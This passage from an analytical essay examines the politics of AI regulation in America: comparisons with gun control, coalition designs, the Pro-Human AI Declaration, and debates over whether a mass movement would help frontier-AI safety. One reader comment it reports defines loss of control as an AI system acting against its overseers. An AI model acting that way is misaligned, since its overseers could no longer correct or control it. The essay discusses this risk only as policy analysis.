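Gioino compares AI to gun control, where large majorities have failed to get their way for decades. In the polls she cites, 56–58% of Americans want stricter gun laws, and close to 90% in both parties support measures such as background checks on buyers. In April 2013, four months after a gunman murdered 20 children at a school in Connecticut, 54 of the 100 senators voted to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales, but the proposal needed 60 votes. Congress passed a more modest law in 2022, which tightened checks on buyers under 21.

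Companies' money explains only part of this. Gilens and Page classified the National Rifle Association, a gun lobby, as a mass-membership group alongside the trade unions. The NRA overcomes Olson's problem partly by offering benefits reserved for members, such as a magazine. Many gun owners also choose candidates based on gun policy, while most supporters of background checks have other priorities. A politician can therefore lose more votes by siding with the majority than by opposing it.

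Support for background checks has also proved weaker in practice than in polls. When Maine held a referendum on extending them in 2016, voters rejected the proposal by about 52% to 48%. Support for independent AI safety standards, which 86% of Americans favour, has not yet been tested by a campaign against a specific bill.

AI shares several of these features. Its majority is broad but not very motivated, since AI came last among the 13 issues in the poll that Bores's organisation commissioned. Supporters of a federal law would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, while opponents only have to block it. Blocking is especially useful to frontier developers because they can already train models without permission. But the same obstacles can protect regulation. In 2025 the accelerationists needed Congress to act, and their proposed ban on state AI laws failed.

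The AI debate differs from the gun debate in ways that are mostly encouraging for the critics. The Constitution protects a right to bear arms but has no comparable provision for training AI models, although companies may argue that some rules restrict free speech. Guns also divide the parties much more sharply than AI does. In a survey from early 2026 that Gioino cites, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AI industry is divided, and it has no equivalent of the millions of gun owners who vote to protect their guns.

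Gun control also shows the limits of publicity. It has been one of the most publicly debated subjects in American politics for decades, and the majority still loses. Culpepper's theory is that managers lose influence when voters start paying attention, which does not mean that a majority will prevail over other voters who care more. AI companies would be much harder to beat if they had the support of such voters, perhaps workers who build data centres or Republicans who see the AI race as a patriotic cause.

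### Which decisions are still quiet

By late 2026, AI as a whole was no longer a quiet issue. More than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres, and the House primary that Bores lost was the most expensive of the election cycle. Seven people he described as major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary.

The parties had been slower to respond. For *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, Winsor (2026) interviewed five Democratic strategists in September, who all thought their party should confront the technology industry more aggressively. They attributed its reluctance partly to big money and timid leaders. Apart from data centres, the party had done little to turn public anger into a platform. The strategists had some interest in calling for a fight, since campaigns pay strategists and one of them had advised Bores. But a poll that Winsor cites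 suggests that voters did not yet see either party as their champion on AI, since 62% of swing voters trusted neither to manage the effects of AI, social media and large technology companies.

Public attention also varies greatly from one decision to another. Whether to build a data centre attracts much public attention almost everywhere. The general pace of AI development began to do so in September 2026, when company leaders called for a slowdown and Trump threatened them over it. The release of a model can also attract such attention briefly, as happened in June when the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

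The decisions that put these general positions into practice get much less attention. Companies set the thresholds at which their own safety frameworks treat a model as dangerous. They decide how to use a new model internally before the public knows it exists, and they negotiate testing agreements with federal officials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also designing their own standards body, which resembles the expert committees that Culpepper says favour business. Few outsiders know enough about these questions to object in time, so step 4 is convincing here even without the disputed findings of Gilens and Page.

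The public is quiet partly because the law requires no permit to train a frontier model, so there is no hearing where opponents can object. A developer building a data centre usually does need a permit, and the hearing gives opponents a date, a place and an official to persuade.

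## The argument for a cross-cutting coalition and the forms it has taken

Training a frontier model involves no public hearing where opponents could meet, so somebody has to bring them together. Step 5 of the critics' argument is that only a coalition across camps and parties would be large enough to win. Writers have proposed at least three designs for such a coalition, and several groups have tried to build one since 2025.

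### What counts as a coalition

A cross-cutting coalition unites members of different camps, parties or social groups behind shared demands, while they keep their other disagreements. A union that fears for its members' jobs and a church that worries about children could both join one and still oppose each other over school funding.

Merging the camps would require much more than a coalition does, because safety-focused and ethics-focused people would have to adopt the same beliefs and priorities. A movement requires less than a coalition, since thousands of people can act for similar purposes, as the opponents of data centres do, without an agreed list of demands or anyone with authority to negotiate.

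A joint letter contains an agreed demand, but signing one doesn't oblige anyone to lobby, spend money or turn down a bad compromise. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, reports that a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter in July 2026, a striking public agreement among employees of rival companies.

A coalition can also unite different camps without crossing party lines. Unions, environmentalists and civil rights groups have different members and priorities, but in America most lean towards the Democrats. Step 5 requires an alliance that crosses both camps and parties, which is much harder to build.

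### Agreeing on a policy and leaving the reasons open

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, took the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people settle on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits cases in which a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute looks intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because people lack the time to reason it through. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

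Scholars who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about the long term could both support, for instance, rules against opaque systems that steer what people see and believe. The first group would want to protect people from surveillance and manipulation by companies. The second might fear that one generation could use such systems to fix its values in place for all later ones. The rules would require the same transparency in either case.

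Stix and Maas support their case with three episodes from the history of technology:

- In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned nanotechnology into a caricature of two irreconcilable sides, and the field missed a chance to press for responsible development.
- In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, and their openness encouraged a wider public discussion.
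- In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and cultivated officials and Soviet colleagues, which prepared the way for the treaty of 1972.

These episodes suggest that experts have more influence when united. They offer less support for step 5, because most of the people involved were specialists. The arms controllers won with a fairly small group that had access to the right officials, which counts somewhat against the claim that only a broad coalition can succeed.

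Stix and Maas accept that an agreement without shared reasons may prove brittle when new questions come up, and that nobody will know in advance where it will fail. They also worry that allies who settle too early may miss a better policy they would have found by continuing to argue. The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on a phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They propose agreeing on something specific instead, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

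Being specific makes a coalition more likely to split early, because members discover sooner what they disagree about. This is probably still an advantage, since a coalition that is going to split does less damage by splitting over its own draft than over a bill in committee.

### Opposing a common source of harm

Another coalition design focuses on the power of AI companies. A few companies build the most capable systems, and they can make decisions that affect millions of people without anyone's approval. That freedom to act alone can contribute to harms as different as a biased hiring tool and a system that nobody can control. On this argument, people who think AI is overrated and people who think it may soon surpass humans can put off their dispute, because restraining the companies would reduce the harm either way.

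Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, make a more cautious case that does not trace every harm to one cause. They argue that the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" gives an opening to technology lobbyists, who oppose practical controls on AI regardless of the motive behind them. Andreessen's manifesto, for example, lists existential risk, tech ethics and social responsibility under one heading, "The Enemy".

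They then look for policies that each camp could support for its own reasons:

- money and expert staff for the agencies that would have to regulate AI;
- research into how to measure AI systems' abilities and risks;
- independent auditors, with a public body to oversee them, as one already oversees the auditors of American companies' accounts;
- a public system for recording AI incidents, backed by powers to investigate;
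- disclosure of training data, internal test results and risk management;
- clear rules on who is liable for harm.

This was a good guess at what legislators would accept. California and New York have since required disclosure and incident reports, and Illinois will require independent evaluation. The explanation for Congress's inaction is harder to confirm. Dozens of AI bills had stalled there by August 2024, but the feud was only one possible reason, and a united coalition would still have faced the same lobbyists.

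Critics of the common-opponent argument can say that the companies are not everyone's opponent, since part of the safety-focused camp works for Anthropic or accepts its money. Some of the danger would also remain if the companies were defeated, because a government laboratory could lose control of a model too. Someone who objects mainly to private power might welcome a publicly owned superintelligence, while Yudkowsky would regard it as just as deadly. The best reply is that a handful of companies train nearly all frontier models today, so rules that bind them would address most of the danger for now, though this would no longer be true if a government took over the work.

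An alliance can also make its members less frank. Safety researchers might stop discussing an odd but important danger because their new partners would find it ridiculous. But partners also bring knowledge. Some safety experts already complain that their field is too insular, and working with people who study labour or discrimination would help.

### AI populism

Jasmine Sun's *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", and not only as a normal technology. Its adherents think that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI on an unwilling public to lay people off and watch them. They care little whether ChatGPT is useful or a driverless taxi is safer. AI populism has a wider reach than the other designs because a person can hold it without any opinion about how AI works or what it may become.

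Sun explains the mood partly with the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's argument that people judge a technology by what it does to their incomes. Telescopes let astronomers do something new, while power looms replaced hand-loom weavers, who fought back. Sun also thinks people use whatever leverage they have. Sun's friends who work in AI complain that blocking a data centre only moves it to another country. Sun says they may be right, but that most people know nobody at an AI company and have no other way to influence one.

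Zohran Mamdani's former campaign manager has since tried to turn this mood into a strategy for AI safety. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), written for LessWrong soon after the midterm elections, starts from the claim that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk would also reduce the companies' profits, as a pause on frontier development or a ban on superintelligence certainly would. It argues that the companies will therefore resist, drawing safety advocates into the kind of fight against corporate power that unions and the populist left have long waged. It concludes that advocates should not expect any frontier company, including Anthropic, to be an ally, and that laws about chatbots in schools or the denial of health benefits belong to the same fight, since they protect society and cost the companies money.

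The opening claim is convincing for a pause or a ban but weaker for audits and disclosure, which a large company can afford and may even welcome if its rivals find them harder to manage. The warning about Anthropic is an untested forecast, because the laws the company has supported so far would not stop it from training a model. themayadecline adds that the company's stock-market listing has made profit its main incentive. Outside shareholders can't force the founders to put profit first, because the founders control most votes, but Anthropic's enormous computing bills also create pressure to do so.

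Populism can also turn violent. Two days after the petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April, two people shot at his door. In Indiana that month, Ron Gibson, a local councillor, woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" after he approved a data centre in his district. Sun regards these attacks as warnings of worse to come. If organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, as Transformer argues, the attacks are a reason to organise populists rather than avoid them.

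Sun is also wary of opportunists. Nobody knows how fast AI is moving, so politicians can cite it in support of whatever they already wanted, from a tax on billionaires to military control of private companies. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, similarly fears that a mass movement would be open to capture, and that funding one from above would make genuine public support look like astroturf. Sun proposes a "grand bargain" that would address the public's main fears and redistribute the gains from AI, but admits to not knowing what it would contain.

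### A training licence under each design

Suppose Congress considered a bill that required a federal licence before a company trained a model above a certain computing threshold. The company would have to submit its plans and pay for outside evaluation, and an agency could refuse permission. Each design would attract different supporters:

| Design | Likely supporters | Why they would support a licence | What could divide them |
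|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reasons left open | Safety researchers, civil rights groups, national security officials | Loss of control; discrimination that nobody checked for; dangerous abilities in the wrong hands | A model that seems safe from catastrophe but discriminates |
| Common source of harm | Both camps, antitrust campaigners, consumer groups | No company should take such a decision alone | A licence that protects the few companies able to get one, or a government that trains its own model |
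| AI populism | Unions, neighbours of data centres, populist conservatives | Billionaires are deciding everyone's future | A licence that brings workers no share of the gains, or that looks like a deal between officials and companies |

Each design would also produce a different bill. Allies who support the bill for separate reasons would probably limit it to tests they could all accept. Opponents of corporate power would also want antitrust conditions, and populists might demand payments to displaced workers. Every extra condition would please some members and give others a reason to leave. Populist conservatives, for example, may distrust a new federal agency as much as they distrust OpenAI.

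Accelerationists would oppose the bill in any form. Their complaint that licences protect large companies would trouble the common-opponent alliance most, because its members joined to reduce those companies' power. The alliance could respond by setting a high threshold and charging fees in proportion to revenue, but officials would still decide who may compete.

Whatever its supporters' reasons, licensing would increase public influence only if the licensing agency held open hearings or had to follow conditions set by elected legislators. An agency that relied on expert reports and private meetings would take the decision away from company boards but give the public little more say in it.

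### The coalitions that exist

The ethics-focused camp acted first. In July 2025, shortly before the White House published its AI plan, AI Now Institute announced a rival, the People's AI Action Plan, backed by more than 90 organisations. Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* later put the number above 130. The backers include the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), Friends of the Earth, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and Gebru's institute, DAIR.

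The plan calls for AI that delivers "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all", and leaves concrete policies to each member. Sarah Myers West, one of the institute's directors, says in AI Now Institute's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate* that the effort centres on giving the public a voice in whether and how AI "gets used". The launch statement accordingly discusses hospitals, schools, policing and pollution from data centres, but not the training of frontier models or the risk of losing control of them. The founding members did not include the main safety campaigns, such as ControlAI and PauseAI, or any prominent conservative group. The plan therefore brings together many social groups, but they are mostly on one side of the divisions between camps and between parties.

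The Future of Life Institute, the safety non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, tried to build a broader coalition by bringing together church leaders, union officials, progressives and Trump supporters in several meetings, the last in New Orleans in January 2026. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out in March and sets out 33 principles under five headings, including "Keeping Humans in Charge" and "Avoiding Concentration of Power". According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the organisers deliberately left out industry leaders such as Altman and Elon Musk.

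An unusual mix of organisations and individuals has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The organisations include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, ControlAI and PauseAI. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed as individuals, as did Ralph Nader, Vael Gates of the group Humans in Control, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. More than 40 organisations supported the declaration at its launch and well over 200 do now, but the longer list overstates that support because it repeats some names and gives a travel website the same weight as a union.

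By the definition above, the declaration is closer to a joint letter than to a coalition, because its endorsers took on no further duties. The institute itself, however, spent $8 million on an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Dawn (2026).

Six months later, some of the same people founded a permanent organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it on 15 September. Its founders include Frank McCourt, who also founded Project Liberty, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Both organisations sit on the steering committee, along with Ergo Impact, the Canadian research institute Mila and the philanthropic Omidyar Network. The members include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital, the Center for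 AI and Digital Policy and an AI governance group at Oxford.

The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and divides its work into five parts:

- coordinating policy at state, federal and international level;
- designing alternative AI systems that are safe, open and fair;
- helping countries other than America and China to work together;
- finding messages that move people from concern to action;
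- creating demand for AI that spreads economic benefits widely.

The coalition has staff and continuing projects, so this is more than a letter. But none of the five parts is a particular bill, so it is not yet clear what the members would refuse to give up in a negotiation.

Some of these efforts share funders. Omidyar is also one of ten foundations behind a $500 million, five-year programme to give people a stake in AI's future, announced in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Funders who support several groups can introduce them to one another, but they can also make a coalition look more spontaneous than it is.

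Guardrails Alliance threatens politicians with opposition rather than collecting signatures. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, describes it as a super PAC for technology workers and unions, launched in June with $5 million to counter more than $100 million from Silicon Valley. Gage lists AI company employees, the AFT and the American Association of University Professors among its backers. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October a group called Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter warning that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations.

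The AFT belongs to the People's AI Action Plan, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration and helps to fund Guardrails Alliance. As a teachers' union, it has reasons to care about jobs, children and what companies sell to schools, and it already has members, dues and staff. Organisations like this may matter more to a coalition than either camp does, because they have solved the collective action problem that Olson described.

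Alex Bores's organisation, Who Decides, seeks common minimum demands and does not spend money on candidates. Bores wants the Democratic Party to agree on a position on AI, and told Gioino that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". The group includes no Republicans, which limits what it can do in a divided government but makes agreement easier.

The most precise demand comes from the organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores. More than 50 grassroots organisations support the pledge, including the climate group Sunrise and the progressive network Indivisible. Anyone can check whether a politician has kept the pledge, but a politician who keeps it can still vote against AI safety bills.

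### Across the parties or through one of them

Public First, the safety-focused camp's main election network, runs one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans because its leaders think both parties have to take responsibility for the issue. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a separate effort to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, Republican Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies in March 2026 to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

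Tomorrow Together, another populist group, sided with one party, the Democrats. Gage says it is led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and that the populist groups want voters to see the Democrats as the party that stands up to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance's partisan position is less clear. Most of its supporters are on the left, but *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that it targeted candidates from both parties, and that one of the five it opposed in the general election was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez.

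The advantage of working through one party is that it already has volunteers, donors and a place on the ballot. It can also make a concern that voters rank near the bottom part of a choice they are making anyway. The risk is that the other party's voters will come to see AI regulation as their opponents' cause, and polls suggest that Democrats and Republicans are already moving apart on the pace of AI.

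The rules of Congress favour a cross-party strategy for federal laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats who want a training licence before Trump's term ends need many Republican votes or need Trump to change his mind, however well they do in elections. They could instead use these years to prepare a bill for a friendlier president.

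California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their AI safety laws, so supporters there did not need a cross-party majority. Step 5 is therefore nearly right for Congress but wrong for states that one party controls. Elections have not settled which strategy works better. In November, the Democrats whom Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, but Democrats in general did very well that year.

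Cross-party deals also require concessions that allies may refuse to make. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft federal bill that offered real safety gains in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group linked to Public First and a member of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over the bill. The advertisements linked pre-emption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings without mentioning the draft's safety provisions.

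The groups may have been right to wait for a better offer, since the state laws are valuable and Congress rarely repeals a pre-emption clause. But a coalition that had agreed beforehand on what it would accept in return for pre-emption could have bargained. Without such an agreement, opposing the draft was the easiest course for everyone.

### Whether the camps' values conflict too deeply

Some disagreements between potential allies are about values, and no policy will resolve them. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI partly to eugenics, and they place much of the safety-focused camp in the same tradition. Religious conservatives want to protect the family and the church from machines, while many progressives care more about who owns the machines. On this view, a coalition of such people will either break up or agree only on platitudes.

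The declaration contains some platitudes. A socialist and a libertarian could both accept that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly", because one would think of taxes and the other of cheap products. "AI must not curtail individual liberty" rules out very little until someone decides what liberty includes.

Other principles are much more specific. The declaration calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm, and for testing chatbots before release for whether they increase suicidal thoughts. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. A poll published with the declaration found that 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, though supporters of the idea chose the wording. Highly autonomous systems that might be hard to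 control would need "pre-development review" by an independent body with the authority to prohibit them, which is close to a training licence. Bannon, Nader and the AFT all signed the declaration, so people with deeply different values can evidently agree on strong measures in principle.

The members' disagreements may still prevent them from agreeing on a law. Endorsers accept only "the spirit" of the principles, and the preamble is in the Future of Life Institute's name alone. Project Liberty Institute, which helped to bring the endorsers together in a permanent coalition, added a note that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". The principle on review does not specify which systems it covers, who would carry out the review or what would count as passing. Stix and Maas warned about such gaps, because members will discover their disagreements only when somebody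 tries to supply the missing details.

The two founding texts also avoid conflict by leaving things out. The declaration does not mention racial discrimination, immigration, the climate or data centres, all of which might have divided its conservative and progressive endorsers. The People's AI Action Plan covers several of these but not extinction or superintelligence. Such omissions let people with different values cooperate, but a group has less reason to spend money and time on a programme that leaves out what its members care about most.

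Supporters endorse the same principles for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute's preamble refers to family, faith, community and national security. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition for the same principles, says that Musk and Altman are treating the world as a laboratory and that AI threatens what people love "just to make the rich even more filthy rich". A conservative who would never sign Ekō's version can endorse the principles through the institute, and a left-wing campaigner who would reject the institute's version can sign Ekō's.

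At least ten organisations support both the Action Plan and the declaration, including Public Citizen, TechEquity and the Tech Oversight Project. Most of them campaign on consumer protection, work or corporate power, and none depends on a theory about superintelligence. AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, which are much closer to the centre of the ethics-focused camp, have not endorsed the declaration. DAIR at least has an obvious reason to avoid a text organised by the Future of Life Institute, given what Gebru has written about the institute's intellectual origins. Old quarrels between the camps may keep out some of their best-known members, while unions and consumer groups join without difficulty.

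The endorsers have also not said how the public would take part. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a vote in Congress, a referendum or several favourable polls. The declaration says that decisions about AI's role in work and civic life "require democratic support". That rules out a decree by a company or a president, but the declaration does not say who would ask the public or what would happen if the public said no.

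## Whether a broad coalition would lose sight of frontier AI

The groups in these coalitions joined for reasons as different as electricity bills and human extinction. Step 6 of the critics' argument is that such a coalition would still keep frontier AI among its aims. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has made the most detailed case against this step. He wants frontier AI regulated, but he thinks a mass movement would make good regulation less likely.

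Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* on 3 September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He argues that:

- the policies worth demanding keep changing;
- supporters cannot see whether those policies work;
- more popular causes would take the movement over;
- politicians would dismiss it as astroturf, meaning campaigning that someone organises or pays for from above and presents as spontaneous;
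- its extreme members would discredit moderate experts.

### Changing demands and invisible results

Leicht thinks people commit to a specific demand and may feel betrayed when leaders change it. But AI policy has to change, because the right rules depend on factors such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing goes into running models rather than training them. He says that demanding a pause at the level of GPT-4, or rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would have left a movement committed to an outdated policy.

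The proposed pause at GPT-4 is certainly out of date. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations, however, is part of European law, and regulators there can extend the same rules to smaller models. A crude number can evidently last if officials may adjust it. A movement can also demand a procedure that would still apply if training methods changed, such as the independent review before development that the Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for. Leicht would answer that procedures don't mobilize the public. He says the modest measures safety groups have pursued, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, are too small to rally people.

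Leicht compares the problem to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people around one policy and could not easily have moved them to another. A reader replied under his essay that much of the same coalition had since reassembled under the same leader, who blamed elites for thwarting Brexit. On this view, a populist movement can thrive on changing demands. But the reader added that this rarely produces good policy, so a movement might survive a change of demands without staying useful.

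Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose because they can count deaths, but campaigners on extinction risk have no comparable measure of progress. Some apparent victories may do harm, as when a company decides not to release a powerful model but uses it internally, so outsiders learn less about it. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says the climate movement's many factions hold together because they all want to slow and reverse warming, but she is unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a comparable goal.

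A campaign can use laws as milestones when its results are hard to see. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK points to the British abolitionists, who formed a committee in 1787 and won a ban on the slave trade in 1807. An AI coalition could likewise track which companies accept outside tests and whether a failed test stops a release. Supporters could follow these measures, though they would show how well companies obeyed the rules rather than how much danger remained.

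### Whether more popular causes would take over

Leicht thinks arguments about loss of control are too complicated to build a movement on, so organisers would have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. People who joined for those reasons would then set the movement's direction, especially in a populist presidential campaign in 2028.

Leicht (2026), in *Press Play To Continue*, applies this concern to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March to halt the construction of data centres. Because almost every other interest in an anti-AI coalition has a larger lobby than catastrophic risk does, he expects negotiators to drop the details that matter most to safety advocates, such as export controls or limits on companies' internal use of models. He also thinks that a pause in America alone would send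 computing power and researchers abroad, and that politicians facing primaries would take the quick victory and leave an international treaty for later.

The bill is mixed evidence for this forecast. It targets data centres, the coalition's most popular grievance, but it also restricts chip exports, which a campaign about electricity prices would hardly need to do. Leicht considers the export restrictions inadequate because supply chains would move over time. Still, their inclusion suggests that worries about frontier AI can influence a populist bill, at least one that is not close to passing.

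Events at the White House fit his theory better. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, by March 2026 Trump was embracing some regulation, with gestures towards child safety and protection from higher electricity rates, while still pursuing American dominance in AI. A politician can satisfy much of a coalition this way without regulating frontier development.

Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks the safety-focused camp would do worse on its own, because Congress will leave out concerns that have no organised constituency. He told Transformer that arguments about safety will not match the industry's money unless their supporters ally with people who have power of their own. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy calls these issues "symptoms" of a deeper problem, which is that a group of investors and executives answers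 to nobody.

Safety advocates have good reason to seek allies, because extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI and they have little prominence to lose. But McCoy does not show that the allies would keep fighting for rules on frontier models once they had won their own demands. A reader of Transformer's essay also disputed the diagnosis, arguing that loss of control means an AI system acting against its overseers, which could happen whoever they were.

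Fortune (2026) offers some support for McCoy. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, there was no public backlash to build on. When two safety leaders left OpenAI a year later, public opposition to data centres still barely existed. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a far larger response, including from Senators Sanders and Cruz. If Fortune is right, anger about other harms drew attention to warnings of catastrophe rather than away from them. But AI had also become much more capable by then, which could explain the larger response.

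### Public pressure and expert drafting

Some campaigners propose to prevent capture by dividing the work. The public would make AI impossible for politicians to ignore, and experts would turn that pressure into rules that work. Leicht doubts that the two efforts would stay connected. If voters only want "AI regulation", a politician can satisfy them with almost any AI law, and the experts lose their leverage.

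In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) adds that broad coalitions are better at blocking laws than writing them. The opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to people on Steve Bannon's show who feared extinction. They only had to agree that they disliked the ban, and they began to divide over what Congress should enact. He would therefore avoid drawing public attention to frontier safety for now, let elected representatives work out a compromise, and have voters judge the record at the next presidential election. He admits that the democratic objection to this "keeps me up".

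Representatives have a right to legislate between elections. But Culpepper found that low public attention also helps companies, and a frontier model that a company trains before 2028 will exist whatever voters decide afterwards. A division of labour in which the public applies pressure and experts draft the policy has a related weakness, because others still make the decision unless the public can reject what the experts draft.

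### Britain's Online Safety Act

Supporters of this approach cite Britain's Online Safety Act as a case in which a narrow harm led to a broad law. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of self-harm material on social media. Her father campaigned, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Attention moved from particular posts to how companies design their platforms. Parliament passed the Act in 2023, giving platforms wide duties and the regulator, Ofcom, the power to enforce them. Ministers can add to its list of priority offences without a new Act. The government has also moved to cover more AI chatbots, after people used xAI's Grok to make fake intimate images.

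Children can avoid the Act's age checks with software that hides their location. The foundation behind Wikipedia challenged the Act in court, Reform UK calls it censorship, and more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it. The government refused and has kept strengthening the Act, which suggests that public support for protecting children can sustain even an unpopular law.

The Russell case is weaker evidence that concern spreads from a narrow harm to a broad one. Ministers had promised a law on online harms in May 2018, about eight months before Russell's father became widely known, so his campaign strengthened an existing effort. The bill also once included duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults, but the government removed them in 2022 after objections about free speech and kept the protections for children.

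The Act also regulates services that people use, which can include a chatbot but not a model still in training. California passed a law on companion chatbots in the same year as SB 53. Concern about children may have increased political support for both, but campaigners still had to write the rules for frontier AI in a separate bill.

### Organised support and the charge of astroturf

Leicht thinks the public's unprompted support for regulation is already valuable to the safety-focused camp. He credits it with defeating the ban on state laws in July 2025, when Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced popular opposition and 99 senators voted to remove the ban. Had safety groups spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, he argues, the ban's supporters could have blamed those groups for the calls to Congress. Politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly for what they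 reveal about everyone else, and activists recruited by a funder reveal less.

Public opinion persuaded fewer senators than the 99 to 1 vote suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's chief advocate, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. The worry about paid support has some basis. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one collaboration it paid for had received 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the popular programme SciShow, which received 1.8 million views. Marc Andreessen has dismissed campaigns about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

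Paying for an audience is advertising, and it becomes astroturfing only when the buyer passes the audience off as spontaneous. Leicht's objection goes further. John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for the general public, asked him how he dared to say that ordinary people had no right to an opinion. Leicht replied that democratic engagement was important and that he opposed only efforts to build it strategically. He thinks nobody needs to build a popular movement that would arise by itself, and that people should probably leave it alone if it needs coordination.

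Few movements could meet this standard. As Olson explained, large groups seldom act without organisers, and having paid staff doesn't make a trade union less genuine. A better test is whether members can replace their leaders and would carry on if a major donor left. A teachers' union funded by its members' dues passes easily, while a list of signatures that a foundation paid to collect may not.

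### When militants help moderates

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme aims or methods than the rest. Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate. He expects this to fail for AI because the two may share funders and few outsiders can tell them apart.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same. In the experiment on climate activism, average support for the moderates was 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it did not, a small effect of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims made little difference.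 The researchers point out that reading about the two groups in quick succession may have made the moderates look better by contrast than they would in ordinary life.

*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, tested something close to Leicht's condition. A radical flank increased support for moderate climate activists only when the moderates openly distanced themselves from it. This supports his warning, but it also means that moderates can address the problem by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. PauseAI did so when it condemned the attack on Sam Altman's house, as did the Center for AI Safety when it parted with Sherman over his remarks about burning down laboratories.

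A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, described in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found many cases in which a movement's radical flank helped its moderates, but concluded that harm to the moderates was more likely when violence was involved.

Researchers disagree about whether protests that turn people against activists also reduce support for their cause. In five of the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), people who disliked extreme protests also became less supportive of the movement's central aim. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive climate protests could alienate people from the activists without reducing support for climate action.

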